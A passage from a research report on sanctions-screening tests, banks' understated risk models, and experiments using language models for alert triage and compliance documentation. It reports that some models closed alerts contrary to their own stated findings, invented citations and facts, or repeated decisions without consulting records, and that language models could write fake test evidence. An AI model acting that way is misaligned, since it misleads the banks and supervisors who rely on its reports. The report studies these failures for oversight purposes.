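But the CBUAE's filter was strict, requiring 90% similarity for the local list and 95% for the UN list, based on the same count of single-character changes as the method described earlier. If the CBUAE also divided by the length of the longer name, one changed letter would prevent a match for any name shorter than ten characters on the local list, or shorter than twenty on the UN list. "Victor Hald" would narrowly match "Viktor Hald" at 90% but not at 95%. Both searches would miss a customer like the one at Bank of Scotland, with three letter changes and no middle name. A bank using the same method with a threshold of 85% would already have flagged everything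 the supervisor could find.

The sample of true cases was also very small, despite the 15 million records. Without the two false matches, the local list yielded 13, several of them the same person or company at different banks. Even if all 13 were independent, finding no misses among them would rule out only miss rates above about 21%. The review is good evidence that UAE banks act on nearly exact matches, but it gives little information about respelled names, where the planted tests found most of the weakness. The supervisor could learn more by repeating the search with a lower threshold and using the passport numbers and birth dates to discard the extra false matches.

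### When artificial cases mislead

The FCA has studied the limits of artificial data in the related field of transaction monitoring. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of artificial bank transactions that the FCA and its partners built so that firms could test new detection tools, including AI, without using real customers' data.

The team began with anonymised bank records. Experts defined known laundering patterns, such as splitting payments to stay below a reporting limit or sending money in a circle through intermediaries, and varied them. A program then generated artificial customers, accounts and transactions that were statistically similar to those in the records, adding controlled randomness so that nobody could identify a real person. The team also checked that established methods found some of the patterns easily and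 others with difficulty, because a test that all tools pass or all tools fail cannot be used to distinguish good tools from bad ones.

The dataset can contain only laundering methods that the experts know about. Tests with planted names have the same limit, because testers alter names in the ways they can think of, while people who evade sanctions may not use a listed name at all. Breach reports to the FCA describe customers who work through relatives, associates, intermediaries and layers of companies. In one case, card payments from sanctioned Russian banks reached a payments firm through a series of processors that hid their origin. The firm found the pattern by investigating, and even a filter with a perfect score in a planted test might have missed it, because the payments may not have shown a listed name.

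Artificial data can also have quirks. Because the program generated each transaction separately, it did not reproduce behaviour over time well, so the team had to build the laundering patterns around selected artificial accounts. Some customers had implausibly many accounts, and some branch codes were inconsistent. Gosland and colleagues warn that firms may treat such quirks as signs of crime. In name screening, the likelier problem is that the test data are too clean. The FCA found real customer records with missing or placeholder dates of birth. A filter that uses dates of birth to rank or discard matches could do well on tidy test records and much worse on real records like these.

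Firms may also tune their systems to the test. Suppose a filter misses 25 of 100 altered names, and the firm adds those 25 spellings to its watchlist. The filter would then score 100% on the same names, but still about 75% on a new set of equal difficulty. The FCA reports that results for both exact and altered names improved during its testing. Firms and vendors may have repaired real faults, which is the purpose of the programme. They may also have learned what the FCA tends to plant, or the FCA may have tested weaker firms first. Scores from firms that took the test twice, with new names the second time, would help separate these explanations, but the FCA has not published any.

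Finally, Gosland and colleagues worry that firms will trust artificial data too much and neglect to check their systems on live data. They recommend using both. For screening, a bank could pair a planted test with the benchmarking described earlier, which runs real customers through a second filter.

### One day, one configuration

A test with planted names shows how a filter performs on the day of the test, but the list or the bank's threshold may change soon after. In 2018 the HKMA told banks that testing once a year or every few years did not give enough assurance. According to AML Analytics, the HKMA asked for tests at least annually in its March 2026 circular, a lower minimum than its 2018 advice implied. The HKMA's *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026) adds that the frequency should match the risk. If faults begin at random times and only a test can reveal them, a fault goes undetected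 for six months on average with yearly tests and about two weeks with monthly tests.

The HKMA also expects independent testers, checks on whether list updates are complete, and explainable logic where banks use AI. Planted names work well for testing AI filters because the tester needs only the output, not an explanation of how the model reached it. But retraining a model can change how it responds to names it used to recognise, so the bank has to repeat the test after each new version, as it should after changing a threshold.

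Most of these tests also check only whether the filter raises an alert. The HKMA's 2017 test left out the quality of the data going in and the investigation of matches. Jersey's left out data validation, the assessment of alerts and reporting to the authorities. A firm could have an excellent filter and still be weak in these areas. In an earlier JFSC questionnaire, 25 of 65 firms said they did not monitor matches that their staff had dismissed, 22 did no quality checks on screening results, and 19 did not reconcile data feeds to make sure they had captured everything that needed screening.

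The FCA describes a retail bank whose system correctly raised alerts after a new sanctions designation. The system would have passed a test with planted names, but the bank released transactions while the alerts passed between teams, partly because it relied on manual steps when few staff were on duty. Among firms reporting to the FCA, only about 44% took a working day or less, on average, to resolve alerts about customers' names, and more than a quarter took three to five days.

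A bank can extend the test to cover some of this by planting a fictitious customer in its main database, following the record through the nightly transfer to the filter, and letting the alert reach an analyst who does not know it is a test. The time until someone restricts the account then measures both detection and response. The record needs a plausible history so that the analyst does not recognise the test, and the bank has to make sure nobody reports the fictitious customer to the authorities as real.

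## Statistical studies of risk models that supervisors had approved

In the FCA's tests with planted names, firms that could truthfully say they used fuzzy matching still missed people on the sanctions list. Sociologists have studied such gaps between an organisation's documents and its work since the 1970s. Their theories are hard to test on sanctions filters, because nobody knows how many true matches a filter has missed. They are easier to test on the risk models that supervisors have approved for banks, because the models' forecasts can be compared with what later happened.

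### Why documents and practice might differ

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt policies, departments and procedures partly because outsiders expect them to. These make an organisation look legitimate, which helps it get money and support whether or not its work improves. Where official procedures would get in the way, managers let staff work differently and avoid inspecting the results too closely, a practice sociologists call decoupling.

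Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. Starling Bank had the first kind, because its policy was to screen against four sets of lists but its system used 39 names. Bank of Scotland had the second kind, because its filter ran as designed but could not recognise a respelled name.

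Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) suggests why checks can miss gaps between documentation and operational safety. Auditors often cannot examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit, so a clean report may show little more than that the records were in order.

The rival view is that documentation should make staff more careful. Once a bank has written down its method, data and forecast, staff know that a colleague can repeat the calculation and that a supervisor can later point out if the forecast was wrong.

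The two views lead to different predictions about a model that has passed every check. If documentation constrains practice, the model's forecasts should be at least as accurate as those of an unchecked model, and its errors should include both overestimates and underestimates. If the checks have become paperwork, the model will meet the written requirements but may be wrong in some respect that nobody measures. Decoupling between documents and practice does not by itself predict the direction of the error, which probably depends on what the bank gains from it.

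Under the international rules known as Basel II, which took effect in 2007, large banks could calculate their capital requirements using their own estimates of the probability that a borrower would default within the next year. A capital requirement is the minimum amount of its owners' money that a bank must have behind its loans and investments, so that losses fall on the owners first. For an unsecured company loan of €100, an estimated default probability of 0.38% meant a capital requirement of €5.19, while 0.54% meant €6.09.

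A bank has to document a model that estimates defaults, validate it and get a supervisor's approval. A year later, the bank knows how many borrowers defaulted. Because a low estimate saves the bank money, studies of these models can test whether documentation requirements keep estimates accurate when a bank has a reason to understate them. This is harder than keeping them accurate when the bank has no stake in the answer.

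### Two estimates for the same German company

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the introduction of banks' own risk models in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use such models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, after the bank showed that it had used the model internally for at least three years. For several years, each bank therefore had some loans under approved models and others awaiting model approval. It reported a probability of default for both groups, but only the estimates from approved models affected its capital requirement.

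A company that borrowed from two of these banks could have two estimates of its probability of default in the same year, only one of which was used to set capital. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of the company's loans. Using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, the researchers found that the estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than the others. Correcting an error of that size in the median estimate would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

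The banks' forecasts from approved models were also too low compared with actual defaults in every year from 2008 to 2012. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, the forecasts were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

The relative error was largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest, for whom a small cut in the estimated probability of default saves the most capital. The table divides the loans under approved models into four equal groups by reported probability of default.

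| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the forecast | Capital per €100, using the forecast | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If capital had been calculated from actual default rates instead of the forecasts, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than the rules required. The safest-rated group accounts for €24.4 billion of that. Sorting loans by their reported estimates exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because loans whose estimates are too low by chance are more likely to land in the safest group. But loans whose estimates are too high by chance are also more likely to land in the riskiest group, and defaults exceeded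 the forecast even there.

The approved models ranked borrowers by default risk slightly better than the unapproved ones, partly because supervisors had held back models that performed poorly. In this respect the checks worked as defenders of documentation would expect, but the approved models underestimated default risk overall.

Behn and colleagues found that when a portfolio moved to an approved model, the risk estimates for its existing borrowers did not change significantly. An examiner who compared those estimates before and after approval would have found nothing wrong. But banks underestimated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more for loans made in the 12 months after the rules took effect than for loans made in the 12 months before. The researchers suggest that banks may have stopped recording unfavourable information that depends on judgement, such as doubts about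 a company's management.

A validator looking at one model would also have struggled to detect an error. Suppose a model covers 500 companies and forecasts a default rate of 0.38% when the true rate is 0.54%. The validator would expect 1.9 defaults a year, while the true average would be 2.7. Suppose also that the validator questions the model only after a year with five or more defaults. An accurate model would be questioned in about 4% of years, and this one in about 14%. Across 50,000 companies, the same error would mean an average of 270 defaults a year instead of the expected 190. If companies default independently, the standard deviation is only about 14, so chance could hardly explain the difference.

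The central bank's own supervisory register contained all the forecasts and defaults. Supervisors had the evidence, or were accumulating it, but it was spread across hundreds of models that they assessed one by one. That is a weaker excuse for the safest-rated loans, where defaults were about nine times the forecast and a much smaller sample would have been enough to show the discrepancy.

### Fifteen banks and their shared loans

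American supervisors collect banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, which several lenders make together. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these data to compare 15 large banks' estimates for the same loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate of the probability of default was from the median for that loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

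Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. If a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its risk estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.70%. The same bank also reported lower risk when its capital ratio was lower, so lasting differences in caution between banks cannot fully explain the result. The link was weaker when the borrowers were publicly listed companies, whose published accounts and ratings leave a bank less room for judgement.

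This is evidence of bias only relative to other banks. If the median was too high, the low estimates may have been the accurate ones. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period awaiting approval, although they knew that the models would later determine their capital. Plosser and Santos partly address the question of accuracy. Low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the variation in interest rates on new loans, which suggests that those banks set prices using information they left out of their risk estimates.

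### Trading losses that exceeded the forecast

Trading models can be checked more quickly because banks record trading profits and losses every day. Banks report value at risk for their trading portfolios, which is an estimate of the loss they should exceed on only one trading day in 100. With 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should average about 0.63 breaches per quarter.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. Breaches averaged 0.09 per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that. The models therefore understated risk during the crisis and overstated it in the calmer years before and after. The average for the whole period was 0.54, which would reassure a supervisor who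 didn't look at the periods separately.

When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more breaches on average in the next quarter. Taking bigger risks does not explain this, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher value at risk and still have one breach in 100 days. But a bank with no intention to mislead would show the same pattern if its models broke down in the crisis just as its equity fell.

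Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to separate the two explanations. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank with four breaches therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. A model's quality is unlikely to collapse between the fourth breach and the fifth, but breaches cluster during a crisis, so a bank that has just had its fifth may be in the middle of a crisis.

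Banks can lower their reported risk without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk differs systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history, and that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods. For example, a bank might calculate its value at risk from only the past year of prices to exclude a market crash the year before. It could describe and justify this choice in its model file without making a false statement.

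### Other explanations for the low estimates

The recession explains little of the German result. A model built on data from good years will underestimate defaults in a recession, but the economy began to recover in 2009 and the approved models were still underestimating defaults in 2012. A recession would also affect both lenders to the same company, yet their estimates differed.

The way banks compete for customers better explains the low estimates. Suppose three banks estimate a company's probability of default at 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5%, and the true probability is 0.4%. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the cheapest loan, wins the customer and is the only one that reports an estimate. The reported estimate is then too low even though no bank has been dishonest. German banks that adopted their own models did expand their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies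 with low estimated probabilities of default.

Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but point to the interest rates. Loans under approved models carried an average rate of 8.8%, against 7.9% for those awaiting approval, and the rates were higher even for the same company in the same year. A bank that won a customer because it thought the company unusually safe should have charged less. The researchers inferred the rates from repayments and company accounts for a small part of their sample, so the evidence that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they reported is suggestive.

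Supervisory approval may have made the models rigid. Supervisors could ask a bank to revise a model if its loan officers overrode the estimates too often, but the officers could still use new information when setting interest rates. This would produce low estimates and high rates even if the bank had no plan to save capital. In the German data, however, estimates and losses diverged more at banks that had permission to model more of the calculation themselves. This is the opposite of what we would expect if rigid rules were the cause, but the comparison was too imprecise to settle the matter.

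Banks can also honestly disagree about how risky a borrower is. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks gave widely different probabilities of default for the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link disagreement to private information as well as to incentives and differences between models. But honest disagreement should have little to do with how much capital a bank has, yet all three main studies found a link with capital.

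The results of those three studies fit a gap between means and ends, though none of the research teams set out to test the sociologists' theories. The German banks built, validated and documented their models largely as the rules required, but the capital requirements still came out too low. Incentives explain more of the pattern than the search for legitimacy does. The errors were larger where capital was scarce, and there would be no obvious reason for that if banks had adopted the models only to satisfy outsiders.

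### What inspectors found at 65 banks

In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) launched a review of approved models at the banks it supervises directly. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (TRIM, 2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, covering models for lending, trading and exposure to trading partners. The investigations produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them high severity. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using the models, but it restricted some until the banks fixed the faults.

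The restrictions, together with model changes that the ECB approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by about 12%, or €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, each multiplied by a weight for its risk, and the bank must hold capital equal to a percentage of the total. At the basic rate of 8%, the increase would require about €22 billion more capital.

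TRIM also allows a rough comparison between reading files and inspecting models. The ECB reviewed the governance, validation and audit of credit models at 55 banks through questionnaires, documents and short visits. It judged that most banks had adequate practices under the rules then in force, and recorded 45 formal findings and 639 lesser deviations. Its 85 on-site investigations of models for consumer and small-business loans produced 2,000 findings, and 67% of them found at least one severe fault in the probability of default. The two exercises covered different subjects and the on-site teams had more time, so the totals cannot show how much inspection adds.

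Some banks had wrongly included customers with no loan or credit line when they calculated their default rates. Suppose 30 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers default in a year, a rate of 3%. If the bank also counts 200 such customers, none of whom defaults, the rate falls to 2.5%.

Other banks miscalculated the long-run average default rate, which they use to set the level of their estimates. The ECB gives the example of a bank that grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%. If the bank instead divides all its defaults by all its borrowers over the period, it gets 2.7%, because the recent years, which had more borrowers and lower default rates, count for more. Inspectors found this error in several investigations.

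A reader of the model file would see only a long-run default rate of 2.7%. Back-testing might not expose faults of this kind either. If a bank pads its borrower count both when it builds the model and when it measures later defaults, the forecast and the outcome will agree because both are too low by similar amounts. To find the fault, an inspector has to recalculate the rate from the loan records.

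Trading models had a similar weakness. Many banks had failed to remove fees and commissions from the profits and losses they used to count breaches. If a bank with a value at risk of €9 million loses €10 million on its trades and earns €2 million in fees, it records a loss of €8 million and no breach. If any of the banks that Begley and colleagues studied made this mistake, they had more breaches than they reported.

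The number of findings overstates how many models did not work. According to the ECB, some findings reflected different national readings of the rules or a lack of guidance, and about 7% of the findings on consumer and small-business models did not concern a binding requirement. The ECB had also chosen to inspect large credit models and models it had reason to doubt. It based those doubts partly on the banks' own validation and audit work, so the files had at least helped inspectors choose which models to examine.

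The ECB (2021) told the press that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated", but the 12% increase does not measure how far banks had understated their risks. Where inspectors could not reliably work out the size of an error in a bank's loss estimates, the ECB often imposed a standard minimum as a precaution. Some of the increase also came from model changes that the banks had asked to make.

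### How far this applies to machine learning

None of these studies examines machine learning separately. A typical model of the period used a conventional statistical formula to estimate defaults from a company's accounts. The ECB's guide to internal models, which it first drew up for TRIM, now allows machine learning if the model is explainable and its complexity is justified. The guide sets out how the ECB interprets the law when it assesses a model, but is not itself law.

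A bank could satisfy both conditions with a model that underestimates risk. An explanation can show why the model rates one borrower riskier than another, but not whether the riskier borrower's figure should be 1% or 1.5%. To justify the complexity, the bank would probably show that the model ranks borrowers better than a simpler one. The approved German models also ranked borrowers better, but they still underestimated risk.

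The main protection is therefore the older requirement that estimates reflect long-run default rates, with a margin for error. This requirement applies whatever technique ranks the borrowers, but the mistakes that inspectors found in the default rates can also occur with any technique. If a bank scales a machine-learning model to a long-run default rate of 2.7% when the correct rate is 3.1%, its estimates will be too low on average, however well the model ranks borrowers.

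Machine learning also makes it easy to build many versions of a model. Suppose a bank builds 20 equally good versions whose average forecasts vary independently around the truth, with a standard deviation of 5%. If it submits the version with the lowest forecast, that forecast will be about 9% too low on average. The bank's documentation could describe that version accurately, and a supervisor would need to see the other 19 to notice the problem. A bank could also choose the version of a sanctions filter that raises the fewest alerts, and no later defaults would expose the choice.

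Retraining a model shortens the time available to check it. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), an engineering paper, warns that changes in the data can invalidate an earlier assessment of a model's risk and that retraining can change which model is best. A forecast of defaults over the next year takes a year to test, so a bank that retrained its model every month would have replaced it about a dozen times before it could fully check the first version's forecasts. European banks need approval for material changes to their capital models, which should prevent the most rapid turnover, but they generally don't need it for a model that ranks sanctions alerts.

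## Experiments on AI screening and AI-written compliance documents

Missed sanctions matches seldom come to light, so researchers have built cases with known answers to test language models on screening. Other researchers have had language models write or judge the documents that supervisors read.

### Language models against fuzzy matching

For *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve staff members Allen and Hatfield (2025) took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists. They paired each with an exact copy, a slightly altered version, a similar entry that should not match, and an unrelated one, which made 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o, a language model that was not part of the main test, wrote the altered and similar versions, and the researchers reviewed them. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited"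 but not "Haven Banking Co."

Eight language models, four large and four small, scored every pair from 0 to 100. At thresholds from 80 to 95, the large models produced, on average, 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. The small models found about as many true matches and cut false positives by 80%.

The gain in detection depends heavily on how good the conventional filter is. The gain was 40% over fuzzy matching on raw text. It fell to about 17% when software first expanded abbreviations such as "Ltd", and to 11% against a method that also chooses among several ways of scoring. A bank with a crude filter could therefore get most of the extra detection from ordinary software. The drop in false positives persisted in every comparison.

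The language models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so raising the threshold from 80 to 95 hardly changed what they flagged. This clustering is a drawback when a model misses a true match. If a fuzzy filter scores a true match at 79, a bank can catch it by lowering the threshold from 85 to 75, but that won't help if a language model scored the same match at 5.

The large models took about three minutes on average to make 400 comparisons, which fuzzy matching finished in about seven milliseconds. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, a large model would need 44 years of continuous computing to compare a million customers with the 3,088 people once on the British list, though a bank could spread the work over many machines. At the same speed, reviewing 10,000 alerts would take 75 minutes.

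To save time, Allen and Hatfield tried a cascade that used fuzzy matching alone for pairs it scored below 45 or above 98, and a language model for most of the rest. This cut the running time by 45% with virtually the same accuracy. But they chose the two limits by looking at results on their own data, so the limits may work less well on other names. They did not measure how much the models cost or how much analyst time the models would save.

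The study also left out individuals, because many of their names on the US lists are transliterations. The ten countries in the study all use the Latin alphabet, while names on the lists come most often from languages such as Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The results therefore can't show whether a language model would have caught the respelled Russian name at Bank of Scotland.

Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) used harder material in *OpenSanctions Pairs*. They released 755,540 labelled pairs of records from a project that merges public sanctions lists, including records of people and names in several alphabets. The project's existing matcher scored 91.3% on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flagged pairs that are true matches. The best language model scored 99.0%. But 77% of the pairs are true matches, so a program that always answered "match" would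 score 87.0%.

A model's F1 score can also improve while it misses more true matches. The existing matcher missed about 6 in every 1,000 true matches, and an open model that a bank could run itself missed 7. Tuning the instructions raised the open model's F1 score from 97.8% to 98.2% but tripled its misses to 21 per 1,000, which probably made it worse for sanctions screening.

### Three models that closed alerts

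Language models are fast enough to review the alerts that a conventional filter raises. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested three models on this task. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, generated 12,200 artificial customers. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, with names written as a Turkish bank might record them, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman". The rest were not on the lists, but many shared a name or date of birth with a listed person.

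A short written policy allowed a model to close an alert only if the customer's date of birth conflicted with every date on the list or the name was clearly a different one. Small date discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that closed an alert only when the dates conflicted. The table's miss counts leave out 20 listed customers whose data contained an error.

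| Method | Listed people missed, of 1,097 | Main cause of the misses | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | None | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | Treated a small date discrepancy as a conflict (18) | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 24 | Closed the alert against its own assessment (17) | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | Treated a variant as a different name (11) | 0.6 |

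The Qwen model's errors would be the hardest for a reviewer to spot. In 17 cases it closed the alert even though its stated findings on the name and date warranted escalation. A reviewer who read only the reasons would have seen a correct analysis. Software can easily compare a model's stated findings with its decision.

Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass the safety test if its miss rate was convincingly less than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed. But the program that generated the customers had a bug. To create a small date discrepancy, it changed one digit of the day, but it used the 18th whenever the new day was 0 or above 28. A listed birthday on the 30th could therefore become the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict.

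The rule correctly closed the alerts on those customers, but the scoring counted each closure as a miss. The models escalated nearly all of these alerts, contrary to the policy, and the scoring counted those escalations as correct. After Huyut removed these customers, the rule missed nobody and no model passed.

The filter that raised the alerts missed more listed people than any of the models did. It failed to flag 83 of the 1,200, including 31% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. This suggests that a bank could benefit from using a model to handle most alerts, which would let it lower the filter's threshold. At the hypothetical bank with 9,955 false positives, Gemma's error rate would leave analysts about 40 of them to review. The bank could then lower the threshold to look for the five people its filter had missed, at the risk of the model wrongly closing about one of the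 45 true matches. Huyut did not test this approach.

### Invented facts and changing answers

Language models can also make up facts. *When the AI Hallucinates, Who Pays?*, by Osterrieder and Baals, gives the hypothetical example of a model that exempts a customer from ordinary checks by citing a Swiss regulatory circular that does not exist. In another example, a model writes that a customer's money came from an inheritance that no document mentions. The inheritance is harder to catch than the circular because it may be true and because it fills a gap in the file that should have prompted a question.

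In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) measured such errors on artificial money-laundering alerts. When a model had only an alert summary and some transactions, 38% of its citations pointed to nothing, and it invented policy at a rate of 14%. This was a hard test because the model had no policy documents to cite. Both error rates fell to 2% with a fuller system that retrieved relevant documents, checked citations automatically and altered facts to see whether the answer changed.

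Even then, about one sentence in eight mentioned names or figures that the cited evidence did not contain. The full system caught 75% of the suspicious alerts, slightly fewer than the 78% that simple rules caught, but it raised far fewer false alarms.

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes an agent that searches for negative news about customers, the kind of search whose results a reviewer misread at Bank of Scotland. The agent scores what it finds and gives each customer an overall risk score with a written summary. The paper's test set uses politically exposed persons as examples of people likely to have bad press. An agent could score well on these cases by recognising prominent names, without reading the articles correctly.

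A model may also answer the same question differently when asked again. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) repeatedly ran agents on 50 artificial compliance alerts, which the agents had to escalate, dismiss or investigate. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 82% of the alerts, and one using Gemini Flash did so on 68%. A small Qwen model made the same decisions in all eight of its runs. Newer models may be more consistent.

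These figures depend on the number of runs. An agent that gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and one alternative otherwise, will give the same answer in every run for 73% of cases over three runs, but 43% over eight. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports fully repeatable answers when temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, was zero. But Khatchadourian requested a temperature of zero for the Gemini agents, and their decisions still varied.

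Consistent answers also don't show that the agent did the work. In a text-only baseline, a Granite model repeated every decision without looking up any records. In a separate data-quality task, Sonnet reached the same decision about a negative trade price in three runs but called the tool that escalates to a person in only one, a difference that a log of final decisions would not show.

### When a vendor updates the model

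A bank validates a particular version of a model with particular instructions and tools. If the bank rents the model, the vendor can replace that version while the bank's own software stays the same. The validation file then describes a system the bank no longer runs. A similar mismatch occurred at Two Sigma, but that case involved misconduct.

Huyut's results show that models with similar overall miss rates can make different kinds of errors. Suppose a bank uses the DeepSeek model, finds that 18 of its 21 misses come from misjudged dates, and adds a software check that corrects those 18, leaving three. If the vendor then switches to Gemma, the check corrects only six of that model's 17 misses, leaving 11. Huyut did not test an ordinary update, which would probably change less than a switch between two developers' models.

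The software around a model matters too. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) argues that validation in one set-up does not carry over to a deployment that supplies the rules differently or changes whether the agent's actions are reviewed. In its tests on banking conduct rules, adding a review by the same model removed 33% of violations. An agent can also change when the documents and tools it consults change, which is one reason *Recursive Governance* (2026) considers one-off validation a poor fit for agents.

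A bank can rerun its test cases on a new version, as *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) describes. It should compare the answers case by case, because two versions could each miss 20 names in 1,000 without missing any of the same ones. It also needs repeated runs of the old version as a baseline. If an agent already gives inconsistent answers on 18% of alerts, a few changed decisions after an update are weak evidence that the update caused them. Above all, the bank has to know that an update has happened, so its contract should require notice or let it stay on a fixed version.

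### 120 files for systems that do not exist

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write a technical file. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge such files. Hardly any real files are public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly cheap model, write excerpts in three steps.

The model first invented a high-risk system, such as a credit score. It then planned whether and how the system would breach a particular article of the Act. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of technical documentation as if it were a provider trying to show compliance. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards breaches.

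Three legal experts, drawn from a team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, rated each excerpt. They rated its plausibility, meaning how likely a large European company would be to give such a document to its assessor, and the median was 4 out of 5. They also rated the probability that the system described complied. None of the systems existed, but 111 of the 360 ratings were the top mark.

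The experts' task was to judge each system as described, so they were not careless. They did not have to pick out fakes among real files, so the study cannot show how often an assessor would be fooled. But it does show that a file can contain what an expert wants to see even when no real system exists. An assessor who only reads the file would have the same trouble noticing that a real credit-scoring system works differently from its description.

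The experts sometimes disagreed sharply. On one credit-scoring excerpt about risk management, one expert gave a 1 and the other two gave 5s. The ten language models tested generally came close to the experts' median ratings. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% of them lower, so a supervisor who relied on it would approve too much.

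Marino and colleagues warn that developers could game such assessments. Suppose each draft for a non-compliant system independently has a 10% chance of passing the assessor's model. A company that writes 20 drafts and tests them on the same model has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.9²⁰).

### AI validators and evidence from test runs

Developers are also building agents that read a model's file, run tests on the model and draft the findings. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that comparing these agents with manual validation credits them with the benefits of digital records and automatic tests, which would have helped without an agent. An agent may also get credit for repeating a discrepancy that one of those tests had already reported. The paper proposes a way to separate these effects and lists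 nine ways in which its own evaluation once produced a misleading pass. It reports no results for any agent, so it doesn't show whether agents improve validation.

Huyut's experiment is a small example of AI helping to produce test evidence. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wrote the code under Huyut's direction. Huyut reviewed the code but did not catch the date bug, which the assistant later helped trace. They had reason to look for an error because the date rule should have missed nobody but had 20 apparent misses.

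The software in the credit-scoring demonstration produces evidence directly from test runs, with no writer involved. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues adapted the format from OSCAL, a US government standard for recording cybersecurity controls. Each check links to the risk it addresses and the policy behind it, and includes a reason for its threshold. A failed check can stop the model's training, and the software automatically opens an item for someone to fix. Having to give a reason might have made someone defend the demonstration's 70% accuracy threshold, although software can't judge whether the reason is good.

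Machine-readable records are nearly as easy to fake as prose. A language model could write a well-formed results file with a believable accuracy figure and a string of characters that looks like a digital fingerprint. The record becomes strong evidence when a supervisor can obtain the model and the data, confirm that the fingerprints match, and rerun the test.

### Local checks that all pass

Even genuine test results can mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) reports a simulation, run at the Spanish bank Santander, of 200 automated components that approve or decline credit. The applicants belonged to two equally creditworthy groups, but one group had thin credit files, which made the estimates of its creditworthiness less certain.

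Each component subtracted a safety margin from an applicant's score. The margin was the component's caution setting multiplied by the uncertainty, which was 0.65 for applicants with thin files and 0.30 for the others. At a caution setting of 0.3, applicants with thin files lost 0.195 and the others lost 0.09. At a setting of 1, they would lose 0.65 and 0.30, so more caution widens the gap between the two groups.

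The local check tested whether each component gave the same decision to applicants with the same adjusted score, and every component passed on every decision. But the components also adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about losses. Over 400 steps, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, against the researchers' limit of 5. In a second version, a monitor measured the overall gap and restrained the components when it grew too large, which kept it at 5.2 points.

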